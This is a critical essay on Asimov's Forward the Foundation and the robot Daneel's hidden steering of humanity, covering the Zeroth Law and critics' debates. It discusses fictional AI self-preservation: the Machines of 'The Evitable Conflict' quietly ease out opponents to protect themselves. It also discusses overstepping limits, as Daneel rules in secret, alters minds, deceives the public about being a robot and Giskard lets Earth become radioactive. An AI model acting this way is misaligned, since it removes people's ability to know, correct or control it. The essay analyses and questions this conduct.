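# Asimov's Forward the Foundation and the robot Daneel's hidden guidance of humanity

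## The novel, the robot and the laws he follows

*Forward the Foundation* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Isaac Asimov. He finished it shortly before his death on 6 April 1992, and Doubleday published it the following year. It belongs to the Foundation series, which is about the fall of a Galactic Empire and the mathematician Hari Seldon's efforts to shorten the dark age that follows. In the novel, the Emperor's First Minister, Eto Demerzel, is secretly a robot. His real name is R. Daneel Olivaw (the R stands for "Robot"), and he is roughly twenty thousand years old. He has spent most of that time covertly steering human history. Asimov describes much of this in other novels, while this one shows Daneel at the end of his time at court.

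The book has four parts and an epilogue. Each part is a long story that can nearly stand alone, as in the earliest Foundation books. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia, Seldon is 40 in the first part, 50 in the second, 60 in the third and about 70 in the fourth, and he dies at 81. Like Seldon, Asimov was ageing and in a hurry to finish his life's work when he wrote the book, and critics noticed. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (*Forward the Foundation*, 1993) found few surprises in the plot and thought the glimpse of Asimov, "obviously personified in Seldon", was the most interesting thing in the book.

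The story opens eight years after Seldon's arrival on Trantor, the capital planet. A demagogue, Laskin "Jo-Jo" Joranum, is spreading the rumour that Demerzel is a robot, which is true. Seldon discredits Joranum, but Demerzel resigns anyway and disappears, and the Emperor, Cleon I, gives Demerzel's job to a reluctant Seldon. Ten years later the remains of Joranum's movement attempt a coup. Seldon survives, but a gardener with a grudge kills Cleon. A military junta takes over, and Seldon goes back to mathematics. His wife Dors Venabili, who is also a robot, stops a plot inside his research project but is killed by a device that is lethal to robot brains and harmless to human ones. His closest colleague, Yugo Amaryl, works himself to death, and his adopted son Raych dies in a rebellion on another world. Seldon's granddaughter Wanda proves able to read and influence minds. She and a few others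 like her go into hiding to start the Second Foundation, the secret guardian of Seldon's plan. The epilogue is Seldon's last recording, and the critics Wimmer and Wilkins point out in *In which a great work is finally completed* that Daneel's name comes up in its final paragraphs.

*Forward the Foundation* is the second of the seven Foundation novels in story order, after *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) and before *Foundation* (1951), though Asimov wrote it last.

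### Two series made into one

Daneel comes from Asimov's robot stories, which were originally separate from his Foundation series about a Galactic Empire. The first robot story came out in September 1940, and for years the stories stayed on or near Earth in the fairly near future. In an essay in *The Foundation Trilogy*, Asimov dated the start of the Foundation series to 1 August 1941, when he was a 21-year-old chemistry student. He modelled it on the fall of Rome, and it had no robots. Daneel first appeared in *The Caves of Steel* (a serial in 1953, a book in 1954) as the partner of Elijah Baley, a New York police detective. Daneel looks exactly like a man, and the two of them solve murders.

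According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, nobody had reason to think the Robot and Foundation series were connected when Asimov more or less gave up fiction in 1958. He returned in the 1980s with a run of long novels that joined them. In these novels, the Empire and Seldon's own career were the results of a robot plot to make sure humanity survived among the stars. Since robots live for as long as someone replaces their parts, Baley's old partner, Daneel, could be the one behind it.

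Daneel's guidance is a late addition. The 1950s trilogy describes a human genius with a plan and gives no hint of a robot backing him. Asimov admitted in the foreword to *Prelude to Foundation* that he had not planned for consistency. Some of the awkwardness in Daneel's story comes from fitting him into a history that Asimov had already written without him.

### The Three Laws

Daneel is an immortal schemer, but he cannot simply do as he likes. The makers of every robot in Asimov's stories build the Three Laws of Robotics into its "positronic" brain. Asimov devised the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell (each later gave the credit to the other), and first published them in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure any person or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second requires it to obey human orders, unless they conflict with the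 First. The Third requires it to protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

The ranking of the Laws settles the easy cases. If an owner tells his robot to hit somebody, it refuses, because the First Law outranks the Second. If he tells it to dismantle itself, it has to comply, because the Second outranks the Third. But Asimov treated the Laws more as pressures of different strengths than as a strict ranking. In "Runaround" a man casually orders a robot with an unusually strong sense of self-preservation to approach something dangerous. The robot circles the danger at the distance where the weak order and its strong self-preservation cancel out. The First Law breaks the deadlock only when a man puts his own life at risk.

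*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as tests of a design, and two of its findings matter for Daneel. One concerns the inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep dragging people away from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation that their work requires, so the authorities have some robots built without the clause. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free not to catch it. The clause is therefore necessary, but a robot that has it will interfere with risks people have chosen to take.

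The First Law, read strictly, gives no guidance when harming one person is the only way to save many. In several of Asimov's stories, robots in this position choose the action that harms fewer people, although they do not yet have a rule requiring this.

### The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict"

The last two stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) move from robots that serve individuals to robots that govern. In "Evidence", a lawyer named Stephen Byerley runs for mayor while an opponent accuses him of being a robot. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin suspects that he is one, and she approves. She argues that a robot in office would be incapable of tyranny or corruption, and that after a decent term he would step down without revealing himself, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. Wimmer and Wilkins call the first part of *Forward the Foundation* a rehash of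 this story, and Demerzel fits her description closely except in the length of his rule.

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052. Byerley is now World Co-ordinator, and four great computers, the Machines, run the economy of the planet's four regions. War and famine have ended, but small things are going wrong. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little. No human can check the Machines, because they were designed in ten steps, with each generation helping to design the next. Byerley asks one to explain the failures, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He notices that the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group opposed to the Machines, and concludes that they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society.

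Calvin tells him he has it backwards. A Machine treats disobedience as data and skews its next instructions so that the disobedient manager still does the right thing. The errors must therefore be deliberate, and she derives them from the First Law. Because the Machines work for everyone, she reasons, the law must forbid them to harm humanity as a whole or, by failing to act, let it come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the destruction of the Machines is the most likely cause of disruption, so they must first protect themselves. They do this by easing their opponents out of important posts, with as little injury to each as possible. The canal engineer loses his project, and a factory owner loses his factory and finds other work. The Machines don't explain any of this to people, because knowing the truth might make them unhappy, which would also be harm.

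Self-preservation comes last in the Three Laws, but Calvin argues that the Machines put it first, even though the wording of the Third Law is unchanged, because they believe humanity needs them.

The Machines practise paternalism, meaning they override or bypass people's choices for what they take to be people's own good. They are not quite superintelligent, if that means being far better than the best human minds at practically everything. Byerley says they are not "super-brains", and one of his regional deputies points out that they still cannot replace the men who grade cotton by feeling it. But humans can no longer control them within economics, and that is enough for them to practise paternalism. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers, "It never had any, really", because people had always been at the mercy of weather, war and markets.

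Byerley partly sees a weakness in Calvin's argument. She treats every failure as part of the plan and the Machine's silence as a sign of kindness, but a Machine that had gone wrong and was hiding it would look much the same from outside. Byerley asks how anyone can take the chance that she is right, and she tells him he must. She admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

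### How the robots reach the Zeroth Law

In 1950 the rule about humanity was still Calvin's reading of the First Law, and it applied to four specialised computers. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), set long after Baley's death, Asimov had two robots work out the rule for themselves and set it above the other three laws. The robots are Daneel and Giskard, who can sense and alter human emotions. According to EBSCO's plot summary, they uncover a plan to attack Earth and must race to prevent a nuclear disaster that would threaten humanity's expansion into space. To stop it they may have to harm the people behind it, which the First Law forbids.

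On his deathbed, Baley told Daneel that one life is a thread in a tapestry, and that he should keep his mind on the tapestry. Baley meant to spare his friend distress at watching him die, but Daneel's reasoning starts from taking the remark to mean that humanity as a whole matters more than any single person.

The robots then realise that a designer can change whom a robot protects by narrowing its definition of a human being, for example to people with a certain accent. The First Law therefore depends on the definition its makers supply. Daneel begins to ask whether robots might modify the Laws too, if humans can, but his brain starts to seize up before he can finish the question. A blog essay, *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), quotes the exchange, in which Giskard faintly tells him, "Go no further," and Daneel, with a hum in his voice, agrees. The reasoning is poor, because a designer's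 ability to rewrite a rule does not give the machine permission to do so. But it gets Daneel used to the idea that something might rank above the First Law.

Once the threat to Earth is clear, Daneel finally concludes that there is a greater law, under which robots "may not injure humanity, or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". It is called the Zeroth Law because it comes before the First. The other three laws each gain an exception, so a robot may now injure a person, disobey an order or sacrifice itself where the Zeroth Law requires it. The change to the Second Law may be the largest, because no human can order a robot to stop once it has decided what humanity needs.

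A human roboticist in the novel immediately objects, "What is your 'humanity' but an abstraction?" A robot can see a particular person and understand an injury to that person, but nobody can point to humanity or see it injured. The robots' later answer depends on telepathy. They reason that a mind like Giskard's can detect the combined hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population, and one can imagine the same hum from the Galaxy, so humanity is something one can point to.

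This answers only half the objection. Hearing the hum would show that humanity exists as a single thing, but not whether a given act would help or harm it over a thousand years, which a robot must judge to follow the Zeroth Law. Clarke suspected the robots of sophistry here, and thought the new law would make them paternalistic. One of Asimov's own robots raises the same difficulty, complaining that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth with "vague groups and probabilities".

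Giskard lets Earth slowly become radioactive because he believes this will drive its people out to settle the Galaxy, and he uses his mental powers against human beings to bring it about. He accepts the Zeroth Law but cannot be sure that he has read it correctly, and the doubt destroys his brain. Before he shuts down, he passes his powers on to Daneel, who acts on the law for the rest of the series with the same uncertainty.

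### Psychohistory and the Seldon Plan

The two robots had no way to estimate how an act would affect everyone. They had talked about "laws of humanics", rules of human behaviour as exact as the Laws of Robotics, which would let them do this. Thousands of years later Seldon invents something close to these laws, psychohistory, which predicts the behaviour of very large populations statistically, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule. In *Foundation* Asimov attaches two conditions to it. The population has to be huge, so that individual quirks cancel out, and the people in it must not know the forecast, because they would react to it. The second condition makes secrecy necessary even if no robot is involved.

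Seldon's equations show that the Empire will fall and that 30,000 years of barbarism will follow before a second empire arises. The fall has too much momentum to stop, but the Seldon Plan aims to shorten the interval to 1,000 years. It relies on two colonies of experts. The public Foundation preserves and develops the physical sciences, while members of the hidden Second Foundation work on the mind and correct the Plan when events stray from it. In *Foundation and Empire*, a mutant called the Mule, who can control emotions, overturns the forecast single-handed, because the statistics apply to masses of people and not to one man like him.

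In the opening chapters of *Forward the Foundation*, which Random House's page for the book reprints, Seldon has just turned forty and feels he has not made "a decent beginning". He reflects that a proper test of his theory would take whole worlds of people, centuries of time and "a total lack of ethical responsibility". Amaryl is more hopeful. He thinks they can cushion the Fall even if they cannot prevent it, provided they get enough years of peace to work in. For that they need the First Minister, Demerzel, to stay in power. Amaryl does not know that Demerzel is a robot, and he wants to protect him despite considering him "an instrument of repression and despotism".

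## What the novels show Daneel doing

Amaryl's opinion of Demerzel is the usual one. *Forward the Foundation* opens with an entry from the fictional Encyclopedia Galactica, in which later historians disagree about whether Demerzel was a ruthless oppressor or a benevolent despot. None of them knows that he was a robot, or that his career started long before Cleon's reign.

In story order, Daneel's guidance begins at the end of *Robots and Empire*, many thousands of years before Seldon's birth. He takes over Giskard's power of mental adjustment, which lets him sense human emotions and alter them slightly.

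In *Prelude to Foundation*, Daneel is at court on Trantor. Seldon, a young mathematician from the planet Helicon, presents a paper there arguing that psychohistory is possible in theory, and Cleon wants to exploit it. A journalist, Chetter Hummin, warns Seldon that the First Minister is hunting him. Hummin also says that the Empire is dying and that Seldon must go into hiding and turn his theory into a working science. He takes Seldon to Streeling University and introduces him to Dors Venabili, a historian who becomes his protector. When Seldon and Dors face execution in Mycogen, a closed religious sector, Hummin saves them. At the end of the book, Seldon discovers that Hummin and the First Minister are the same robot.

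So Daneel was both the hunter and the rescuer. The chase also helped Seldon's work, because it took him through enough of Trantor's eight hundred sectors to see that this one varied planet could stand in for the Galaxy in his research. Seldon bears no grudge. Years later he reminds Daneel that he had to hide until he could report some progress, "after which you allowed me to remain in safe obscurity".

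### Why he wants psychohistory

Daneel wants psychohistory because the Zeroth Law gives him no way to measure harm to humanity. When he leaves office, he says he must work for humanity's good "insofar as I can determine what that might be". Over dinner, he asks Seldon whether psychohistory can show him "the route to safety" that he cannot see. Seldon has nothing to offer after eight years' work. Daneel says he would settle for a sketch or a single principle, because even that would be better than guesswork.

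Daneel's telepathy doesn't solve the problem, and Dors uses Seldon's own mathematics to explain why. Seldon believes in a principle he calls minimalism, which holds that every change to history has side effects, and that these are unpredictable unless the change is very small. Dors points out that changing a mind carries the same risk. Daneel has adjusted Seldon's mind so that he cannot tell anyone except Dors that Demerzel is a robot. Seldon had no wish to tell anyone, so the adjustment could be tiny and had no significant side effects. But Joranum hates Demerzel, and to change that, Daneel would have to alter his whole personality, which could hurt Joranum, other people and possibly humanity.

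According to Dors, Daneel tries to run the whole Empire by making small changes to people's minds. His power therefore works best on people who already agree with him and worst on determined enemies, which is why he needs Hari Seldon's help against the demagogue Joranum even though he is First Minister and can alter minds.

### The Joranum affair

Joranum has built his movement from nothing in three years. He promises equality among Trantor's sectors, and his slogan is "Government is the people". His message is popular in Dahl, the poor sector where Amaryl and Raych grew up. Seldon and Amaryl like the slogan too, but Amaryl is sure that Joranum doesn't mean it. Joranum wants to replace Demerzel, and he tells Seldon that he wants psychohistory so that he can "rule the Empire more efficiently".

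Daneel works to contain the discontent and talks Cleon out of arresting or executing Joranum, which might start a rebellion. He tells Seldon that he doesn't mind losing office if his successor will keep slowing the Empire's decline, but that having Joranum succeed him would be fatal. Their argument becomes circular, because Daneel must stay in power for Seldon to finish psychohistory, and they need a finished psychohistory to keep him in power. Seldon leaves in despair but solves the problem without mathematics.

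Seldon first notices that Joranum's hair looks too perfect. Joranum claims to come from Nishaya, an obscure world of goat herders, but he has no Nishayan accent, and an official there has never heard the folktales he tells in his speeches. Seldon concludes that the hair is artificial and that Joranum is a runaway from Mycogen, whose people remove all their body hair. Other Trantorians find Mycogenians ridiculous, so exposure could ruin him politically. Mycogenians also descend from the people of Aurora, the planet whose roboticists made Daneel, and they still believe in robots, which most of the Empire thinks of as characters in children's stories.

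Seldon sends Raych, now twenty, to Dahl to tell Joranum that Demerzel is a robot. Raych believes this is a lie, because Daneel's adjustment prevents Seldon from giving the secret away. Seldon assures him, with difficulty, that Demerzel is not a robot and asks him to claim the opposite. Joranum's guards arrest Raych after a fight in a bakery, and he gets an interview by having them pass on the word "psychohistory". When Joranum asks why he cares, Raych says that he is a human being and doesn't want a robot running the Empire. Joranum, who grew up on robot stories, believes him. He likes the sentence so much that he puts it on a flier and attributes it to a boy of about ten.

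Within two days Joranum has support across Trantor, and there are reports of soldiers cheering him. Cleon demands action, but Seldon tells him to do nothing. Seldon and Dors teach Demerzel to laugh in a secure room. He understands jokes only intellectually, so he has to memorise the sound, and he tries to make his eyes twinkle by imagining that they are irritated. He then gives a broadcast speech that doesn't mention robots. The first question afterwards is whether he is a robot. He waits, laughs, and asks, "Must I really answer that?" The audience laughs with him.

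Seldon has also sent proof of Joranum's origins to Sunmaster Fourteen, the leader of Mycogen, who denounces Joranum for blasphemy. To avoid making Joranum a martyr, Seldon advises Cleon to offer him a choice between a Mycogenian trial and exile on Nishaya. Seldon expects him to choose exile and the movement to fall apart once its leader has chosen safety.

The episode is more uncomfortable than its comic tone suggests because the accusation was true. Daneel never says that he is human, but he laughs so that people will believe he is, and they remain wrong about who has been governing them. Someone could reasonably object to having a robot in charge, but Asimov never has to answer that objection because it comes from a young man who thinks his own accusation is false and a demagogue who wants Daneel's job.

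In "Evidence", Byerley faces the same charge. His opponents try to X-ray him, and he fends them off by insisting on his privacy. He finally convinces the voters by punching a heckler, something the First Law should prevent a robot from doing. Calvin points out afterwards that a robot could hit the man if the man was a robot too. Wimmer and Wilkins find the solution in *Forward the Foundation* more psychological. Demerzel only has to make the question seem silly. A 2013 post on the fan blog Wikifiction explains that people have forgotten positronic brains by Seldon's time, and nobody would think of testing Demerzel for one.

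### The resignation

Demerzel resigns anyway. He tells Seldon that repeated crises have brought him to the point where "the consideration of the Three Laws paralyzes me". He has suggested Seldon as his successor, and Cleon has agreed because he thinks psychohistory defeated Joranum. When Seldon protests that it didn't, Daneel replies that this doesn't matter, because an emperor who believes Seldon has the answers will follow him eagerly. He also advises Seldon to try some of Joranum's ideas about equality, which are "not bad ideas in themselves". A few minutes later Seldon goes after him to say one more thing, but the room is empty except for a robe draped over a chair.

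The Wikifiction post suggests that Daneel engineered his own exit. The theory has some support, since he gets a reliable successor, the research gets the Emperor's support, and he had told Seldon at dinner that their only hope was for Seldon to "make something unforeseen happen". But Asimov never confirms it, and Dors, though she works for Daneel, describes his predicament before he admits to it himself. On the plain reading, the Laws have made him unfit for high office in a crisis.

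### After Demerzel

Seldon holds the post for ten years. In his first year, jealous officials pay a sergeant to shoot him, and Dors disarms the man and threatens him until he names the others. Emperor Cleon has eleven people executed, which appalls Dors. Seldon had proposed exile or prison, but he reluctantly comes to agree with Cleon, because an attack on Seldon is an attack on psychohistory. Later, when Dors wants to go with him into danger, he tells her that "to protect me is to protect psychohistory and the entire human species". Daneel might have said the same, but the First Law makes any injury to a person difficult for him, while Seldon has only his conscience to restrain him.

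Joranum's remaining followers make the next attempt. They dose Raych with desperance, a drug that leaves people too hopeless to resist orders, and send him to shoot his father. A security officer, Manella Dubanqua, kills Raych's handler just in time. In the confusion a gardener, Mandell Gruber, picks up the dead man's blaster and murders the Emperor. Gruber, who has no political motive, is about to become Chief Gardener, a desk job, and wants to stay outdoors.

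At their dinner Daneel had assured Seldon that "no individual is ever truly crucial", himself included. The gardener's effect on events is hard to reconcile with that claim. Wimmer and Wilkins compare the gardener with the Mule, except that at this early stage an ordinary man with a grudge can upset Seldon's forecasts. Daneel's absence may not be to blame, since he had been gone for ten years and Asimov gives no hint of whether he would have noticed an unhappy gardener.

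After a military junta takes over, Seldon secures his own safety and Manella's by resigning and endorsing the new government. About ten years later the junta's leader, General Tennar, summons him because an adviser has said that favourable predictions would help prop up the regime. Wimmer and Wilkins admire how Seldon tricks Tennar into imposing a poll tax, a charge on every person, "without ever saying an actual word in its favor". Seldon and Amaryl's equations predict that riots will break out before the tax takes effect. Seldon is a little disappointed when Tennar decides to start with Trantor alone.

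Amaryl says that if the riots don't come, everything they have worked out is wrong. The tax is therefore an experiment as well as a plot. Seldon had ethical doubts at forty about testing psychohistory on whole populations, but at sixty he runs a test on forty billion people without telling them. He has learned to work much as Daneel does, by giving someone a small push they don't notice, though without telepathy.

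### Dors Venabili

Daneel assigned Dors to guard Seldon, and she continues to do so after Daneel leaves. She reports to Daneel in a crisis but doesn't like spying over trifles. Seldon sometimes wonders whether she stays with him out of love or obedience. Dors is puzzled too, because her orders covered only Seldon's safety, yet she has come to need him. Daneel says he never foresaw a happy marriage between them. When she asks him about her feelings, he tells her that he has also had companions who made thinking easier, and that the pleasure of their company outweighed the regret of losing them.

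Summaries of Dors's death differ. In the Wikifiction post, a new device destroys her while she is saving Seldon, with no mention of her killing anyone. Wimmer and Wilkins write that she breaks the First Law and kills her attacker before he can go on to Seldon and Amaryl. In the novel, Dors confronts Tamwile Elar, a mathematician on Seldon's project who hopes to become its director, and accuses him of slowly poisoning Seldon and Amaryl with the field from a machine they use in their work. She clutches her chest, winces and sways while she is still making her case. Elar tells her that the field is harmless to humans and that the two men are just getting old. He has persuaded the junta that they must remove her because Seldon will be safe as long as she is alive. The device is already destroying her before she strikes Elar, so killing him cannot have started her collapse.

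She identified the right man but, as Wimmer and Wilkins observe, got almost all the details wrong. As a robot, she did not age, and she had mistaken human ageing for sabotage.

Daneel's name comes up again in the epilogue, about forty years after the scene in the empty room. By then, the humans of the Second Foundation can also influence minds, which is Daneel's main talent.

### Gaia, Galaxia and Trevize's choice

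When Daneel leaves Seldon, he says only that he has "other things in the Galaxy" to attend to. Asimov had already described them in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set about five centuries later. Golan Trevize, a politician from the Foundation, goes looking for Earth, finds it radioactive, and meets Daneel at a base on the Moon. Daneel says he encouraged psychohistory and founded Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single mind. Gaia is the first stage of Galaxia, in which the whole Galaxy would share one mind.

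According to the Wikifiction post, a single galactic mind would give Daneel a "humanity" that he could understand and protect. This would remove the old objection that humanity is only an abstraction, but it would do so by remaking humanity to fit the law.

Daneel leaves the final decision to Trevize, who has a gift for reaching the right answer on too little evidence. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Trevize has to choose between an empire under the Foundation, an empire under the Second Foundation, and Galaxia. He picks Galaxia without knowing why, then searches for Earth to find out. He eventually concludes that he chose it because a united species from another galaxy might one day attack a divided humanity.

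Leaving the choice to a human suits the Laws better than imposing Galaxia would. But Daneel helped shape all three options, one man chose for quadrillions of people, and some later writers suspect that Daneel arranged the choice too. Daneel's first brain lasted ten thousand years, but each replacement has been more complex and more fragile, and the latest is failing after six hundred. He plans to merge it with the brain of a child from the planet Solaria so that he can guide Galaxia to completion.

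### His means of guidance

Daneel relies on five main methods, and some form of each appears in *Forward the Foundation*. His largest project, Gaia, appears in the other novels instead.

| Method | In *Forward the Foundation* | In other novels |
|---|---|---|
| Office | He serves Cleon as First Minister, then resigns | He already holds the post in *Prelude to Foundation* |
| False identity | He lives as Eto Demerzel and laughs off the truth | He also poses as Chetter Hummin in *Prelude to Foundation* |
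| Placed companions | Dors guards Seldon and reports in a crisis | He brings Dors and Seldon together in *Prelude to Foundation* |
| Mental adjustment | He keeps Seldon from revealing his secret and won't risk altering Joranum | He receives the power in *Robots and Empire* |
| Choice of successor | He recommends Seldon to Cleon | He plans to carry on himself, in a merged brain, in *Foundation and Earth* |

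The novels are good evidence of how Asimov imagined hidden guidance and the difficulties he saw in it. He gave Daneel a power that is risky to use on his enemies and a conscience that can paralyze him under pressure. The novels can't show that hidden guidance would work, because Asimov decided how every gamble turned out. Before the broadcast, Seldon tells Dors that he can only hope his judgement is right, and it is right because Asimov made the audience laugh. The case for Galaxia depends even more on Asimov, since it rests on the judgement of a man he made unable to choose wrongly.

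## How critics and later novelists judged Daneel

Asimov's readers disagree about whether he approved of what Daneel does. Some see Daneel as a guardian and others as a secret despot, and the novelists who continued the series after Asimov's death turned this disagreement into a conflict between robots. Critics can show which patterns recur in the novels and which questions no character asks, but not whether hidden rule would be good or bad for real people. When critics interpret a scene in opposite ways, the text doesn't always show which reading is right.

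### Guardianship

In *Lectio praecursoria* (2017), a published speech, Jari Käkelä summarises the doctoral dissertation on Asimov that he defended at the University of Helsinki in 2016. One of his themes is guardianship, which he defines as "the constant management of the course of humankind" by enlightened heroes or other entities who take power over the masses. In the pattern he describes, a crisis threatens society, someone who understands history steps in and bypasses democratic procedure, and the good result excuses the doubtful means. People resent being managed, but Asimov usually concludes that the managers must stay hidden, and a still more secret group often turns out to be managing them.

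The Joranum affair fits Käkelä's description, though he doesn't mention Daneel in the speech. Daneel and Seldon defeat a popular leader with a trick, and one unelected minister then hands over to another. The novel also has the hidden layers he describes. Zachary Reger, in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, notes that Seldon calls the Second Foundation "the Empire's guardians" in *Forward the Foundation*. Daneel stands behind Seldon, which adds another hidden layer.

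Käkelä compares Asimov's heroes to the lone gunman of the western, with knowledge and quick thinking in place of the gun. Such a man looks like a hero if he saves the villagers and leaves, but uncomfortably like a tyrant if he stays to govern them. Demerzel does both, since he runs the Empire for years and then vanishes, but only to work on a larger project.

In an earlier article, *Managing and Manipulating History*, Käkelä looked at how Asimov and Robert Heinlein justify such heroes. He argued that a constant sense of emergency postpones any serious thought about slower, more democratic solutions. One of Heinlein's characters remarks that "there is nothing in this world so permanent as a temporary emergency". Käkelä also rejected the common view that psychohistory makes history deterministic. Psychohistory gives probabilities, and the few people who know them decide what to do, so the future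 is fixed only for everyone else. He thought Asimov had little need to discuss the morality of this elite because its reliance on reason seemed to make its benevolence automatic.

The article is about the early Foundation stories, which have no robots, but both points apply to Daneel. His makers really did build benevolence into him. The excuse of an emergency fits him less well, because although the Empire is collapsing in *Forward the Foundation*, he has been intervening for about twenty thousand years, in good times as well as bad.

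*Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, an online essay on the whole series, makes a similar complaint about the last part of the novel. Seldon revives his failing project with the help of mental manipulation, and nobody asks whether this is moral or whether people should want a future under invisible telepaths.

### Master and servant

On 12 April 1996, Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin discussed Asimov at a conference in Riverside, California. The three American science fiction writers had signed contracts the year before to write new Foundation novels with the approval of Asimov's estate. In the edited transcript, *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997), they speak partly as critics and partly as novelists looking for plots.

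Brin had long wondered why Asimov put robots into the Foundation series. He thought Asimov had spent decades arguing with himself, with each solution creating the next problem. Asimov first made whole populations predictable, then saw that unexpected events would throw the predictions off, so he added the Second Foundation to correct for them. But that created a permanent ruling class of telepaths, which Brin thought would hardly appeal to an American liberal. Robots solved this because they have no children and can't found an aristocracy. Brin called them "trustworthy eunuchs" and compared the Empire to imperial China, with its honest officials and its preference for stability.

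The robots then caused another problem, because master and servant had changed places. Humans were now predictable, and the robots had memory and free will. Brin has retold this account on his blog, where his posts include *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox* (2023). In a 2015 post he wrote that the humans, supposedly the masters, had forgotten their past and lost control of their future. He thought Asimov invented Galaxia to put humanity back in charge.

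*Forward the Foundation* supports Brin's point about memory. Demerzel can laugh off the charge that he is a robot only because people have forgotten that robots like him ever existed. But the novel doesn't support Brin's description of the robots as all-powerful. Daneel needs a mathematician to rescue him from Joranum, and the Laws of Robotics eventually force him to resign.

Brin's sequence is also tidier than the order of publication. Galaxia may answer the problem of robot rule, but readers saw that answer before most of the problem. Trevize chose Galaxia in a 1982 novel, while Asimov published the Zeroth Law in 1985 and revealed Daneel as the founder of Gaia only in 1986.

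Brin sees Asimov as honestly facing the flaws in his theory. A fan's review of Brin's later sequel, also titled *Foundation's Triumph*, offers a more practical explanation, that Asimov was trying to keep a series going. The reviewer argues that the stories have no suspense if the Seldon Plan always works. The Mule restored the suspense, but the Second Foundation removed it again by defeating him, so Asimov needed Gaia as a new power that could beat both Foundations. The reviewer adds that Asimov's editor, Campbell, had insisted on the Mule. Both explanations could be right, since a flaw in the theory is also a source of plots.

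Benford thought Asimov had an obvious reason to join the two series, since both are about control. The robot stories are about whether the Three Laws are enough to control robots, and the Foundation stories are about controlling history. Asimov combined them by putting robots in control of history. Benford added that a conspiracy set up to fix things usually needs a second conspiracy to fix the first. He blamed this way of thinking on the influence of Marxism. Carl Freedman, an audience member, objected that Marxist theory rules out conspiracy as the driving force of history.

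Whatever its source, the theme of control fits *Forward the Foundation* better than Brin's reversal does. Daneel controls the Empire until the Laws of Robotics, which control him, force him to resign.

### Did Trevize choose freely?

The panel's moderator, the pharmacologist Joseph Miller, noted in Daneel's favour that although the robots had set everything up over thousands of years, the final choice between the two Foundations and Gaia still "had to be made by a human being", Trevize. Miller compared Trevize to the observer in some interpretations of quantum mechanics, whose measurement turns several possible outcomes into one.

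Brin replied that the robots had arranged the choice as well. He argued that the Zeroth Law lets them do anything they can rationalise as good for humanity, but they still feel the older Laws "like an itch to be scratched", so they would be more comfortable if a human ordered them to carry out their plans. According to Brin, they raised Seldon to be obsessed with predictability and then asked him to make society predictable. They also raised Trevize to believe he is always right, so that he would "ultimately order them to do what they've already decided to do". When Miller said that the robots seemed to know there were only three possible futures, Brin answered that this was merely what they told Trevize.

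The novels give the theory some support. Asimov treated the Laws as pressures, so a robot could well want an order it doesn't strictly need. Daneel had also used this method before, when he staged the chase that led Seldon to take up psychohistory.

But nothing in Asimov's novels shows robots raising Trevize, and his behaviour counts somewhat against the idea, since robots who needed a confident order could have chosen a more confident man. Trevize has to search for a reason for his own decision and, according to *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, he thinks Galaxia is the best solution but doesn't want to be part of it.

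Brin also claimed that the robots must already have had some form of psychohistory, or they couldn't have designed such a stable Empire. This is hard to reconcile with *Forward the Foundation*, where Daneel begs Seldon for even a sketch of the theory. Miller's compromise, that the robots had a version they weren't happy with, fits better.

The dispute is partly about whom to believe. Brin said the new novels had to respect the events in Asimov's books, but not everything the characters say about them, because a character may be biased or repeating hearsay. That rule is reasonable for a story about a deceiver, but it also makes Brin's theory almost impossible to refute, since he can treat any statement against it as part of the deception. Byerley had the same problem with the Machines. Miller is closer to what Asimov wrote, and Brin's version is an addition that Asimov left room for.

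### Was Galaxia the answer?

Reger, a lawyer in Washington, approaches Daneel through Asimov's politics. He argues in a 2025 essay for the *SFRA Review*, the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, that Asimov believed in political centralisation all his life. In the stories, nations give way to four regions, then to a world government, a galactic empire and finally Galaxia, with some setbacks. Reger quotes a 1987 magazine editorial in which Asimov argued that somebody was going to govern him, either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully, and wrote, "And I may be wrong, but I vote for the distant bureaucrat."

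Reger sees Daneel as "a paternal figure" like the Machines, and thinks humanity seems likely to fall into irrationality and violence without him. He is fairly comfortable with where Daneel leads humanity. He thinks Galaxia avoids the despotism of an empire because its members keep their individual awareness while sharing a common mind. He says that meeting Daneel eases Trevize's doubts about choosing Galaxia.

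Brin read the same ending as the permanent end of "the adventure of human individuality" and was sure that Asimov would have revised it. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* agrees that the ending wasn't meant to be final, because the novel closes by hinting at two new dangers: aliens from outside the Galaxy and Fallom, the Solarian child. Asimov considered continuing the story but died without writing a later sequel, so nobody can be certain.

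The editorial is good evidence that Asimov liked large governments, but not that he liked secret ones. One of his examples was the thirteen American states, which gave up some of their powers voluntarily and under a written constitution, an opportunity Daneel's subjects never had. Käkelä and Reger describe much the same pattern in the novels and differ mainly over whether to stress the unity it produces or the people it leaves out.

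### Robots against robots

The three panellists' novels make up the Second Foundation Trilogy: Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) and Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999). In these novels, unlike in *Forward the Foundation*, Daneel faces opponents who know what he is and object on principle.

These opponents are other robots. Giskardian robots, named after Giskard, accept the Zeroth Law, while Calvinian robots reject it. At the panel, Brin explained that Calvinians think humans should be obeyed and should know the truth about their past. They revere Susan Calvin, which is odd because she welcomed the Machines' secret rule in "The Evitable Conflict".

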